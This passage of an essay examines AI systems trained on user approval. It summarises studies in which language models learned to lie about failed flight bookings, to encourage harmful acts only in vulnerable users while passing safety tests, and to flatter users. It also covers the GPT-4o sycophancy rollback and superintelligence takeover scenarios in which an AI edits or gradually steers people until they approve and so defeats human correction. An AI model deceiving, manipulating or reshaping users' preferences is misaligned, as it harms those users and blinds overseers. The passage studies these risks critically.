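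Mond could ask what use an open future is to someone who will never want a different one. Feinberg also saw that an adult's approval can't justify the upbringing that produced it. He answered that children have their own temperaments and talents from the start, so good parents can follow these and let the child take over more and more of her upbringing. But the factory also makes the liftman's temperament and talents, so he has none of his own for a good parent to follow.

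An open future would still be useful as protection against the designers' mistakes, because people who can come to want something else may discover that the designers chose badly. Every childhood closes off some possibilities, so designs differ on this test only by degree. The test gives a strong objection to the liftman's design, a much weaker one to *Walden Two*, and almost none to parents choosing a child's eye colour.

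Lenina once came close to such a discovery. As a little girl at school, she woke in the night and noticed the whispering voice for the first time. She lay awake for half an hour, frightened and wondering, until the repetition soothed her back to sleep. Her gladness at not being an Epsilon would have been worth more if she had been able to ask in the morning what the voice was for and argue with the answer.

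## AI systems trained on the approval of the people they influence

A chatbot or a news feed can change what people like even if nobody intends it to, whereas the officials in *Brave New World* choose people's tastes deliberately, before creating them. If developers train a system to win its users' approval, it can succeed by giving them what they want or by changing their wants to match what it provides.

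Developers often use reinforcement learning to train AI systems on people's approval. The system tries different actions, each action earns a numerical reward, and training makes the high-scoring actions more frequent. In many products the reward comes from users, for example through clicks or a thumbs-up button. The usual mathematics represents a person's wishes by one reward function, a rule that scores every event, and assumes that the rule never changes.

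*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) drops the assumption that people's preferences stay fixed. In its example, a woman called Alice asks her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food, then later tells it to ignore that and order fast food. The assistant has to choose which request to follow. If it has spent the intervening months soothing her worries about her health, it has also helped to produce the preference behind the second request.

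The model combines the usual parts (the state of the world at each step, the actions open to the AI and a rule for what happens next) with the person's "cognitive state", written θ. This covers anything that affects how she scores events, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, so her earlier and later selves can score the same event differently, and the AI's actions can change the earlier self into the later one.

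### Turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist

Bob dislikes conspiracy theories. At each step, an AI system can expose him to them or do nothing. Exposure turns him into a believer, and doing nothing returns him to his original outlook. He scores exposure at −100 in his original state and +100 as a believer. Carroll and colleagues report that the total score for converting him becomes higher than the total for doing nothing at the third step, which is consistent with a score of 0 for doing nothing.

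| Steps the system plans for | Bob's scores if it always exposes him | Total | Total if it does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | −100 | 0 |
| 2 | −100 + 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | −100 + 100 + 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 4 | −100 + 100 + 100 + 100 | 200 | 0 |

A system that plans one step ahead should leave Bob alone. With two steps it gains nothing either way, and with three or more its best plan is to keep him supplied with conspiracy theories for as long as it can. In symbols, it maximises

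$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

*H* is the number of steps (the horizon), *s* is the state of the world and *a* is the AI's action. The subscript θ*ₜ* means the person scores each step with the preferences she has at that step. Carroll and colleagues call this real-time reward and argue that recommender systems trained on clicks come close to maximising it.

The original Bob objects only once, and the believer approves at every later step. A stronger objection would only delay the result. If the original Bob scored exposure at −1,000 and the believer scored it at +1, the total would turn positive at step 1,002. Someone who scrolls through 200 posts a day would reach that step in less than a week.

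Carroll and colleagues proved a related result for a person with two possible reward functions and a change that can't be undone. A system that maximises real-time reward over a long enough horizon will change her if her average score after the change can be higher than the best average she could have without it.

The sums treat the two Bobs' scores as if they shared a scale, as the invented numbers for the vampires did. Someone who accepts the scores and the adding-up could say that Bob really is better off converted. Carroll and colleagues reply that philosophers dispute both adding up well-being over time and comparing one self's scores with another's. They chose the numbers to resemble what Bob might say if asked in each state. This is a good reason to doubt that the total measures Bob's welfare, but the model is no less relevant, because a training program that counts clicks adds up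 both Bobs' clicks whether or not they are comparable.

Stopping systems from planning ahead would protect Bob, but it wouldn't prevent harmful influence that is rewarded immediately. Clickbait gets a click now and makes people trust the feed less later, so a system that looks only one step ahead will choose it, while one with a longer horizon may learn to avoid it. This was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons. Although a longer horizon helps when people come to dislike what the system did to them, it makes things worse when they come to like it.

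### Eight choices of judge

Real-time reward can favour converting Bob, so developers could let a different version of the person do the scoring. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives by testing them on Bob and several other invented people. One is Derek, adapted from an example by Parfit, who longs to be a poet. His AI assistant could motivate him to become one, but he would then hate the life and score it at −10 a step.

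| Objective | Whose scores count | What the AI does to Bob | What it does to Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each step | Converts him | Leaves him alone |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Converts him | Pushes him into poetry |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry |
| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have given without the AI | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry |
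| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each step, but the AI may not alter how the preferences develop | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |
| Myopic reward | The person's now, for the next step only | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry |
| Privileged reward | Those of one version, chosen in advance | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice |
| ParetoUD | Those of every version the person could become | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |

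Final reward makes later approval the goal. The case for it is that people often understand their lives better in hindsight, as the adult reader understands her childhood lessons better than she did at the time. But it ignores the original Bob's preferences. Once Bob is a believer, he scores every past exposure at +100, so converting him earns 100 even with a horizon of one, and 400 with a horizon of four.

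The system gets its highest score from Derek by pushing him into poetry and then stopping at the last step. This is presumably because Derek goes back to longing for a poet's life once he no longer has it, so the version of him who judges the whole period is the one who wanted that life. The system's plan therefore determines which version of Derek scores it.

Carroll and colleagues think this objective resembles reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method used to train chatbots such as ChatGPT, because people compare the answers after reading them. The resemblance is loose, and they also list the method under myopic reward, since the training usually considers one answer at a time.

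Initial reward uses the person's original preferences, which works well for Bob as long as he starts out disliking conspiracy theories. If he already believes them when the system learns his preferences, the best plan under this objective is to keep him a believer. If he then lost interest, the system would draw him back in, against his current wishes. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". Asking Bob for his preferences again every few months might not help, because a believer will say he wants more of the same.

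In another hypothetical case, Charlie begins using a therapy chatbot while he endorses unhealthy ways of thinking. If the chatbot follows the values he had on the first day, it may keep encouraging thoughts he would otherwise have come to question. Relying on the earlier self also doesn't stop the system from changing people. Derek's original self wants a poet's life, and the only way to satisfy that wish is to turn him into a man who can't stand that life.

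Natural shifts reward relies on the unaltered counterpart. The developers estimate which preferences the person would probably have had at each step if the AI had done nothing, and weight each preference's score by its probability. If Charlie would have outgrown his unhealthy ideas by spring without the chatbot, the chatbot stops serving them then. This avoids the worst kind of lock-in, and it protects Bob, who would never have become a believer without the system.

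The unaltered Derek, however, keeps wanting to be a poet because he never finds out what it is like. His scores push the actual Derek into a life that the unaltered Derek never has to live. An unaltered counterpart escapes the AI's influence but also misses everything the person learned from it. This objective also gives up on using AI to help people improve beyond what they would have managed alone, which is the main purpose of a tutor or a therapist.

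Nobody can observe the unaltered version of the person either, and developers may not even agree on what counts as doing nothing, since a news feed, for example, has to show something. In their clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues treat showing ordinary news as doing nothing, and admit that the choice is somewhat arbitrary.

The last objective in the table, ParetoUD, gives every version of the person a veto. A policy, meaning the AI's whole plan of action, is acceptable only if

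$$EU_\theta(\pi) \ge EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for every reachable } \theta$$

The left side is the total that version θ of the person expects from the policy π, and the right side is the total that version expects if the AI does nothing. If several policies pass, the developers choose one that they can't improve for any version without making it worse for another. The original Bob vetoes any plan to convert him, even if the believer he would become approves of it.

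This is the most careful of the eight objectives. Carroll and colleagues show that each of the others can produce a policy that some version of the person thinks is worse than having no AI. But this objective may never allow the AI to do anything. If a child hates her reading lessons and scores them below no lessons, the objective rules them out, even if she would be grateful for them as an adult.

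The rule also gives a veto to versions of a person that only manipulation could produce. If a system could turn Bob into a compulsive gambler, its plan to help him save money has to satisfy the gambler too. The more ways a system has of changing someone, the more versions of that person its plans must satisfy.

The remaining objectives fail in similar ways. Constrained real-time reward forbids the AI to affect how preferences develop, so the AI also does nothing in most of the examples. Privileged reward leaves the difficulty unsolved, because someone must choose the right version of the person in advance, such as the idealised one in Eliezer Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition.

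Developers can't solve this problem by studying the scores more closely. In another example, an AI personal trainer can nudge a tired person into exercising, and once she feels energetic she wants the nudges to continue. Her scores have the same structure as Bob's. Most people would probably allow the trainer some nudging but stop the system that converts Bob to conspiracy theories. A rule based only on the scores has to treat the two alike. Telling them apart requires other information, such as whether exercise is good for her and whether the theories are true.

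Another limitation of the model is that Bob can score what the AI shows him but not being changed. He can't say that he would accept the occasional conspiracy theory but objects to anyone making him a believer. Carroll and colleagues accept this limitation, but it matters here because many committed patients had the same complaint.

### Chatbots trained on simulated users

This work was theoretical when it appeared in 2024, and it assumed that developers already knew every reward function and how it would change. Its examples of real harm were clickbait and sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter people and agree with them. Later that year, Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained language models on the approval of users played by other language models (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024).

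The researchers began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developers had already trained to behave safely. It held short conversations with simulated users, who gave a thumbs up or a thumbs down. The researchers trained the model on those ratings, collected new conversations and repeated the process. They did this in four settings, and harmful behaviour appeared in them within a few rounds.

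In one setting, a user asks the chatbot to book a flight, but the booking tool fails and the user can't see the failure. The chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to question whether the trip was a good idea. In therapy-like conversations, it learned to encourage users who wanted to take drugs or steal. With users who asked about politics, it learned to agree strongly with whatever they seemed to think.

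In these three settings, the training mostly taught the model to mislead people or tell them what they wanted to hear. The man with the imaginary flight approves because he doesn't know the facts, and he will stop approving when he learns them at the airport. The fourth setting comes closer to Bob's case. A user asks for advice on whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. If he goes ahead, the simulation gives him a good experience, which can raise his ratings in the rest of the conversation. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks so that more users would go ahead. The influence helps produce the approval, but only because the researchers built the simulation that way, and they call it unrealistic.

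Not all real users would be so easy to win over, so the researchers repeated the therapy conversations with mostly sensible users. Even when only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognise them from how they described themselves, and it encouraged them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. A random sample of 100 conversations would include, on average, about two with a vulnerable user. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between this model and the original.

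Williams and colleagues then tried to prevent the harm. Mixing in conventional safety training did little, even when it made up three quarters of the data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, this filtering stopped the model from lying, but the model learned to steer users away from booking, which is harder to detect.

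One of the trained models also wrote out its reasoning before it answered. In that reasoning, it almost always justified the harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being, and it sometimes justified deceiving users as being for their own good. Such text is poor evidence of how a model reaches its answer, but a developer who read it might find it reassuring, as people once found Stone's idea of the grateful patient.

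The experiments give little support to the prediction about long horizons. When the researchers tried horizons of up to ten steps, training became unstable and harm didn't increase significantly compared with one or two steps. They blame their training method and expect manipulation to become more effective with better methods. They may be right, but this is still a prediction from the theory.

### A flattering update to ChatGPT

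In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI had made several changes at once, including an extra reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Its early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user ratings probably amplified the problem. It published no figures, and nobody outside the company can tell how much of the flattery came from the ratings.

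Users' approval misled OpenAI before the launch. The company had given the new version to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Its automated tests also looked good, but none of them measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. Managers weighed these few vague objections against the good test results and satisfied users, and chose to launch, which OpenAI later called the wrong decision.

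The testers' doubts deserved more weight than their number suggested, because most people will like a flattering model whether or not it serves them well. The testers also judged the model against a separate standard, a written description of how it should behave, which discourages sycophancy.

Unlike Paul's vampires, some of the people affected did not stay pleased. OpenAI finished releasing the update on a Friday and, after two days of watching early use and user feedback, decided the model was not behaving as it should. It began restoring the old version that Monday. This is somewhat reassuring, but the people most won over by the flattery would have been the least likely to complain.

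In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This should help with flattery that people tire of, just as a longer horizon helps with clickbait. It would not help Bob, because converting him improves his long-term satisfaction.

### People who felt more in the right

OpenAI could not show how its update affected people because it had no comparison designed to measure this. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two randomised experiments with 1,604 people.

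The researchers first tested eleven models that the public was using. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had voted that every one of these writers was in the wrong. On average, the models told the user they were not in the wrong in 51% of these cases. The forum's majority can misjudge a quarrel, but it would be surprising if it did so half the time.

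In the first experiment, 804 people read about a quarrel and one AI response to it, and imagined themselves as the person who had asked the AI. In the second, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers randomly assigned each person to a flattering or non-flattering version.

| | Imagined quarrel | Own quarrel |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right, on a seven-point scale | 2.04 points higher with flattery | 1.04 points higher |
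| Willingness to repair the relationship, same scale | 1.45 points lower | 0.49 points lower |
| Rated quality of the responses | 9% higher | 9% higher |

People also trusted the flattering version more and were more willing to use it again. Because people were randomly assigned to a chatbot, the flattery must have caused both the change in their opinions and their higher ratings. This is the best evidence so far that an AI system can shift someone's judgement and earn approval by doing it.

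However, the experiments can't show whether people rate the chatbot highly because it convinced them that they were right or because praise is pleasant even when it doesn't change them. Only in the first case would their approval result from the modification. The figures also compare the two chatbots with each other, so part of the gap may come from the unflattering one making people doubt themselves.

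Cheng and colleagues collected the ratings right after the conversation, before any participant had gone back to the friend or sister they had quarrelled with and seen how things went. A participant's opinion of one quarrel is also very different from her core preferences. She may have left the study feeling blameless about a missed birthday but still valuing her family as much as before.

### Half a million ratings

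Cheng and colleagues controlled what the chatbots did, whereas *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied ordinary use. It analysed 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025, using automated tools that kept individual chats private. Two of its four authors worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

Researchers looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs about reality, lead her to leave moral judgements to the AI, or lead her to let it make decisions that should express her own values. Severe risks were rare. The most common, distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, which would be 76,000 a day for a service with 100 million daily conversations. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of at least one kind. A version of Claude classified the conversations,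 and in a test more than 95% of its ratings fell within one level of a human's.

A separate sample covered more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of these distortions had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

In cases where something had visibly gone wrong, users who had adopted false beliefs during a conversation still gave more thumbs up than average, while users who had acted or judged against their own values gave far fewer. The second result is partly a product of the method, because the researchers identified many of those cases from expressions of regret, and people who regret a conversation rarely praise it.

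The individual summaries help explain the difference. One group of users had sent partners or relatives messages that Claude drafted. Many regretted it immediately and said things like "it wasn't me". Another group had come to believe in conspiracies or secret surveillance. Some ended relationships or lost money because of these beliefs, but most kept believing them.

Someone who sends a message may get an angry reply, which gives her a reason to reconsider that came from neither her nor the chatbot. The closest case in these data to the converted Bob is someone who believes that the police are following him. He may take every parked car as confirmation, and he also rates the conversation by that belief: if the plot is real, a chatbot that confirms it has done him a great service.

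But the conversations can't show that Claude converted him. Sharma and colleagues found that users typically sought validation and then built on it, so many may have arrived with the suspicion half formed. A believer would naturally give a thumbs up to a chatbot that agreed with him, even if it hadn't changed his mind. The researchers also couldn't know how the same users would have rated a more sceptical answer. Users choose whether to rate a conversation, and those who do may not be typical.

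The researchers also offer a more generous explanation, that some people may want to defer. A tired woman who asks Claude to write to her landlord may be acting on her own values, which include not spending the evening on the letter. The researchers define distortion by whether a judgement or action fits a person's authentic values, and they admit that conversations rarely reveal what those are. The dispute between Frankfurt and Mele therefore arises in their cases too, but they know much less about each person than either philosopher told readers about his examples.

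User approval also affects a model's behaviour indirectly. Companies often train a second model, called a preference model, to predict which answers people will prefer, and use its predictions to reward the chatbot. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts designed to draw out the worrying behaviour, generated 32 answers to each and had the preference model pick among them. Its choices were neither much worse nor much better than the answers overall, so using a preference model this way would not make the problem much worse, but it wouldn't correct it either.

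### Asking the same people again

Each Claude rating measures a user's short-term view of a single conversation, and Sharma and colleagues did not follow users from one conversation to the next. They found that risky conversations became more common among the rated ones, especially from around June 2025, but they couldn't say why. The users, the model, or the kind of person who rates conversations may have changed. None of this shows whether anyone's values changed over months of use.

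To show that a chatbot causes self-validating modification, a study would need to record what people care about before they start using it, then randomly assign some of them to a less flattering chatbot for several months. It would need to ask everyone again while they were still using their chatbot and after a few weeks without it. Doctors could do roughly the same with the Parkinson's patient by turning down the current. If a user's enthusiasm for the chatbot's advice faded during the break, the conversations had probably been sustaining it.

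If the enthusiasm lasted, the result would be harder to interpret. She might have learned something true about herself, as the child learned to read, or she might have changed permanently, as Bob would if doing nothing no longer brought him back. Researchers would then have to look at what had happened in her life and ask other people about it. If she had stopped speaking to her brother after a chatbot called him a narcissist, his account would be biased too, but not by months of the chatbot agreeing with him.

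## A superintelligence that edits humans until they approve

The brother can help because the chatbot hasn't changed him too. A superintelligence, meaning an AI that far outperforms humans at nearly every mental task, might be able to change both of them, along with everyone else who could give a second opinion. Nobody has built one, so the idea that it might edit people until they approve rests on argument and can't be tested by experiment.

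1. A superintelligence comes to care, at least a little, about whether humans are satisfied or approve of how things are.
2. It can raise their satisfaction by changing the world to suit them or by changing them to suit the world.
3. Once it understands brains well enough, it finds changing people easier, or finds that this fits better with its other goals.
4. The people it changes sincerely approve.
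5. Anyone who judges the outcome by asking them will therefore conclude that it went well, whatever the AI did.

The first three steps are claims about what an AI would do, and any of them could be wrong. The last two would hold for any modification this thorough. So even if nothing like this ever happens, someone who plans to build a superintelligence can't reliably check it by asking people whether they are happy, because people modified this way would say yes even after a disaster.

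### Where the argument comes from

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, described an early version of this scenario in blog posts from 2008. He was criticising the computer scientist Bill Hibbard's proposal to reinforce a superintelligence's behaviour with human smiles. The plan would seem to work at first, because a weak AI can get smiles only by making people happy. A stronger one could manufacture smiles some other way, or feed its own cameras pictures of them. Rewarding happiness instead doesn't solve the problem, because the AI could rewire people's brains to keep them happy. Yudkowsky stressed that this kind of failure appears only when the AI is already too powerful for anyone to correct.

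The AI researcher Stuart Russell raises the problem in more general terms in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, which summarises the approach of his book *Human Compatible* (2019). He lists as unsolved the problem of ensuring that AI systems have no incentive to change people's preferences to make them easier to satisfy. His example is social media algorithms that maximise clicks and learn to make their users more predictable. He presents this as fact but cites only a magazine article that he co-wrote. Predictable users also may not approve of what they are shown, since someone can click on every outrage in her feed and still hate the feed.

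The image of an edited humanity comes from the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. In an answer titled *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, they imagine an AI that ends up with drives a little like curiosity and conservationism, and that might preserve a version of humanity it has "edited to be more palatable". They compare this to people who love nature but would remove the mosquitoes that kill children if they could.

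Yudkowsky and Soares say such cases are examples, not predictions. They expect that a superintelligence would not care about humans in any way that helped us, and that if it did, the result would be stranger than anything they describe.

Their edited humans also differ from those in the numbered argument, because the editing makes them palatable to the AI but not necessarily content. An AI that liked quiet humans could make them quiet and miserable, and they might say they were unhappy if asked. But Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that an AI's preferences would distort one another. If it wanted humans to be both quiet and satisfied, it could make people who love being quiet.

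### Would changing people be easier?

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI uses 10 units of resources a year to keep a woman satisfied as she is. Altering her takes 500 units once, and afterwards she is content on 1 unit a year. The alteration saves 9 units a year, so the AI recovers the 500 units in about 56 years. Over a thousand years, altering her uses 1,500 units in total, compared with 10,000 for serving her as she is. As with Bob and the conspiracy theories, planning further ahead makes changing the person more attractive.

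However, a superintelligence might not need to save resources. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss an AI that devotes only a millionth or a billionth of the universe's resources to people. Even a billionth of the Sun's output is nearly 20,000 times the energy humanity uses today. With that much, an AI that only wanted people to be reasonably satisfied could serve them as they are. The argument that an AI would edit people to save resources is much stronger if the AI always wants more satisfaction, because it could use whatever it saves to produce more.

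Some wishes also conflict, so no amount of resources could satisfy them all. Two candidates can't both win the same election, and Russell points out that if everyone wants to be the all-powerful ruler of the universe, most people will be disappointed. An AI that aimed at complete satisfaction would have to change what some people want, or deceive them about what they got. Step 3 is therefore plausible for an AI that pursues satisfaction without limit, and doubtful for one that doesn't.

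### Approval, or what people want now?

If an AI values how satisfied people are at any given time, an altered person's satisfaction counts as much as anyone else's. If it instead values what people want now, altering them will usually count as a failure, because most people don't want an AI to rewrite their minds.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has argued in online exchanges with Soares that even slight kindness could mean respecting what others want on their own terms. People care a little about what cows want, not just about having cows they like to look at. If we tried to help some creatures and they plainly hated the help, most of us would try something else. Christiano thinks an AI could easily have a little of the same attitude, since developers train it to imitate humans and to seem kind. An AI that used even a tiny share of its resources this way could leave people alive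 and recognisable. He doesn't think this makes it safe to let AI take over, and has put the chance that a takeover would kill billions of people at about 50%.

Soares replied that humans aren't a clear example of this attitude. He suspects that if we met a young alien species, we would be tempted to teach it the meaning of friendship rather than simply grant its wishes or leave it alone. The exchange moved him a little towards thinking that an AI with strange goals might keep humans and warp them instead of killing them.

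Christiano's reply is strongest against sudden alteration, because people, unlike mosquitoes, can say that they don't want it. This weakens the comparison with conservationists. But well-meaning people, such as the parents in *Katz*, have often overridden others' plain objections. A trace of kindness would protect us only if it included respecting our refusals.

Yudkowsky and Soares think that most ways an AI could care about people's wishes would go wrong. They doubt that an AI would pick up values just because its training text mentions them, but suppose for the sake of argument that it acquires a small preference for "free people getting what they want". They list ways the AI might interpret that preference. The last column of the table adds a guess about what people would say afterwards.

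| What the AI does | Result | Later approval |
|---|---|---|
| Grants every wish without safeguards | Someone wishes for humanity's destruction | Nobody is left to ask |
| Keeps people apart and grants them limited wishes | Most people ruin their minds or lives | Many would probably complain |
| Satisfies spite as well as love | Cruelty fills the world | The victims would complain |
| Governs by the values of the 2020s for ever | People outgrow the rules | Later generations would complain |
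| Lets people develop but steers them | They become what the AI prefers | They would probably approve |
| Counts nearly all animals equally as people | It builds a paradise for nematodes, which are tiny worms | Any humans left would probably complain |
| Puts digital copies of people in a simulation and leaves them alone | The first to master it become permanent dictators | The dictators would approve |

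Surveying people is still worthwhile because it would reveal most of these failures. It would be least likely to reveal the steering, because steering changes the people who answer.

The list doesn't show how likely each reading is. Anyone can write down many bad readings of a request, and a superintelligence would know which reading people intended. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this, but say that the AI would also have to care about the intended reading. Whether it would depends on how training shapes an AI's goals, which is an open question.

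### Russell's machine that isn't sure

Russell wants developers to stop giving machines fixed goals and instead build machines whose only objective is to realise human preferences. Such a machine starts out uncertain what those preferences are and learns about them from human behaviour. Its uncertainty gives it a reason to ask questions and to let people switch it off, because it may learn about their preferences from their decision.

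Russell illustrates the approach with Harriet, who wants to climb Everest, and her robot, Robbie. A crude robot would carry her to the summit. A better one would understand that she wants the challenge and might have to accept her right to risk her life. But if Robbie changed Harriet into someone who loves being carried up mountains, everything she said and did afterwards would confirm that he had chosen well. His uncertainty about her preferences would no longer protect her, because he would know the ones he had installed.

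Russell also adopts a principle from the economist John Harsanyi, that a person's own wants are the ultimate standard of what is good for her. The principle stops programmers from imposing their taste on Harriet, but it leaves open whether the standard is what she wants before Robbie changes her or after.

The online summary *Can We Align AI by Having It Learn Human Preferences?* reports that Russell wants the machine to pursue people's preferences themselves, not a substitute. This rules out fake smiles but not installed preferences, which are still real ones. His proposal in Noema's *Human-Compatible AI* is more useful: machines should learn to predict which life each person would prefer. The summary compares this to showing people films of their possible lives. Harriet could watch the film in which Robbie changes her and reject it, which Bob could not do in Carroll and colleagues' model.

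This works only if Robbie shows Harriet the films before he changes her and treats her answer as binding. The review *Are Humans 'Human Compatible'?* reports that Russell asks whether it could ever make sense for someone who prefers A to choose to prefer B. Sometimes it does, since a smoker may want to lose the desire for cigarettes. A rule that let the AI make only the changes people already want would allow the smoker's change and protect Harriet. Like ParetoUD, it would also rule out the reading lessons.

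### An AI that loves people

Prinzing, in *Friendly superintelligent AI*, proposes telling the AI to love humanity rather than to satisfy it. He sets aside the difficulty of teaching a machine what "love" means. By love he means the love between friends and family, along with compassion for people in need. He cites research in which people found it very contradictory to say that two people loved each other if neither cared about the other's well-being for the other's own sake.

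Someone who loves you doesn't always give you what you ask for. A friend might not help you get the house by the sea you want if he thought it would be bad for you. So a loving AI would have no reason to chase approval, and the first step of the argument would not apply to it. Prinzing also expects such an AI to be strongly reluctant to impose its own ideas of the good on people, because autonomy is an important part of well-being.

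But the proposal now depends on the AI's idea of well-being. Prinzing mentions a religious zealot who converts people by force and sincerely believes this helps them. He answers that the zealot's beliefs are false and that a superintelligence would be better informed. He adds that people largely agree on what is good for someone, even if they disagree about why.

Theories of well-being probably agree in ordinary life, where pleasure, friendship and achievement often come together. An AI that can edit brains could separate them, for example by giving a lonely man all the warmth of friendship without any friends. It would then need to know whether friendship is good in itself or only because it feels good. Philosophers who know all the relevant facts still disagree about this, so greater intelligence might not settle it.

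Prinzing suggests that the AI could learn from real loving relationships, which he counts as an advantage over extrapolated volition, the proposal to follow what people would want if they were wiser. But loving parents shape their children's values without asking, and a superintelligence might see all of us as very young and do the same to us.

### Would anything be lost?

Some people would say that step 5 gets the right answer, because if the altered people are content, the outcome is good and nobody has lost anything that matters. This view comes naturally to hedonists, who think well-being consists of pleasure and the absence of pain.

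This view should be taken seriously. If the change painlessly ended depression, grief and loneliness for everyone overnight, anyone who objected that humans shouldn't live like that would have to explain to a person in despair why this matters more than her relief. Objectors are also judging from their present attachments, and outsiders have often misjudged lives unlike their own. If people had always been this content, hardly anyone would vote to introduce grief, although their reluctance would be the kind of approval in dispute.

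Hedonists shouldn't rely on approval, because it isn't the same as pleasure. An AI could alter people so that they sincerely endorse lives in which they feel very little or suffer a good deal of pain. A hedonist would therefore have to check how the altered people feel.

She must also accept that truth has no value of its own. Yudkowsky imagines a parent whose daughter leaves on a one-way voyage to settle a distant part of the universe. The parent is proud of her and never expects to hear from her again. If the ship is lost, an AI that cares only about happiness will not tell the parent. A hedonist can ordinarily object to lies because they tend to be discovered and cause misery, but a superintelligence could make sure that the parent never found out.

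If only the total amount of pleasure matters, even altered humans are an inefficient way to produce it, and the AI should replace them with simpler minds that only feel pleasure. Hedonists can avoid this conclusion by counting only the people who already exist. If they count all pleasure equally, their defence of altering humans to be content gives the AI no reason to keep any humans.

Not every hedonist would approve of the editing. As Russell notes, Mill valued intellectual pleasures far more than mere sensations, so he could object if the AI removed people's capacity for intellectual pleasure.

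None of this refutes hedonism, since a committed hedonist can accept all these consequences. But she would be risking everyone's future on a disputed theory of well-being. If the theory were wrong, there might be nobody left who could notice, because the AI would have altered everyone who might have disagreed.

### A little at a time

Altering people suddenly leaves evidence. If they object on Monday and are delighted on Tuesday, their letters and recordings will show the difference, and anyone the AI did not alter will notice that something has happened to their friends.

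Gradual influence is much harder to detect. Soares pointed out to Christiano that people with inconsistent preferences might endorse every step of a process and still end up somewhere they would have rejected at the start. Suppose we could place a woman's values on a line from 0 to 100, and she starts at 0. She will accept any move of one point but would refuse a single move of more than ten. Each year the AI asks permission to move her one point, and she agrees. After 11 years she has gone further than she would have accepted in one move at the start, and after a century she is at the other end of the line, having agreed to every step.

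We can't condemn this just because her values have changed so much, since ordinary history also changes people's values a great deal. Prinzing points out that slavery was thriving 200 years ago and that people still alive remember racial segregation in the United States. Some of our ancestors would have been appalled by values we are right to hold. Freezing everyone's values would preserve the current generation's mistakes, which is one of the bad outcomes Yudkowsky and Soares list.

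The AI's influence is more worrying because a single agent is choosing the direction to suit itself. As in *Walden Two*, everyone would get the same push, so few people would be able to notice a mistake. The AI could also disguise its influence as ordinary change, because people in each generation expect their children to think differently.

The two methods also wrong people differently. Sudden alteration plainly violates what someone wants at the time. With gradual influence, she agrees to each step, so her complaint, if she has one, is probably that the AI knew where the steps led and didn't tell her.

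### Asking first

An obvious safeguard is to make the AI ask people before it changes them. In *Humble Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel suggests designing a superintelligence to be humble, cautious and unwilling to act alone. It would seek approval, take a small step, see how people reacted, and reassess. It would present both sides of an argument fairly and not manipulate anyone.

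Asking first is better than relying on later approval, because the change can't have produced an answer that came before it. This solves the problem if the AI has no influence over the answer. But a superintelligence, like Chwang's scientist, could manufacture consent beforehand as easily as afterwards. It could choose when and how to ask, and much of what the person heard in the preceding months. If it could get a yes to bad proposals as often as to good ones, that yes would be no better as evidence than the vampires' recommendations.

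Schwitzgebel's rule against manipulation would solve this if the AI kept to it. Safety would then depend on the AI's motives, which people couldn't confirm by looking at their own answers. A reader, Jared Harris, raised a related worry in a comment on the post. Schwitzgebel had suggested that an AI might learn from Daoism to let things take their course, and Harris feared that this could become invisible manipulation, with people believing they had done everything themselves. Schwitzgebel was inclined to agree.

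His advice to take small steps has another problem, because the woman went from 0 to 100 in small steps, with permission each time. She would be safer if the AI had to show her, at every step, where she had started and where the path was likely to end. She could also keep a record of her earlier reasons, like the notes that Meier and D'Sa would show Ruth when her stimulator is off. But her record would help less each year, because she would read it with values the AI had already changed.

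Schwitzgebel also wants other superintelligences with different views to take part in the discussion. This is more promising, because a rival with different goals would have a reason to expose manipulation. The safeguard would fail if the systems shared goals or found it easier to make a deal with one another.

People could keep the power to correct the AI instead. Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI's willingness to let humans modify it when they realise they have made a mistake matters more than its having exactly the right values, although they expect this willingness to be hard to maintain as AIs become more capable. Editing people would defeat this safeguard even if the AI accepted every correction, because nobody it had altered would want to offer one. The people in charge of correcting it would need to be people it had had little chance to influence, and they would be hard to find if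 most of the world talked to it every day.

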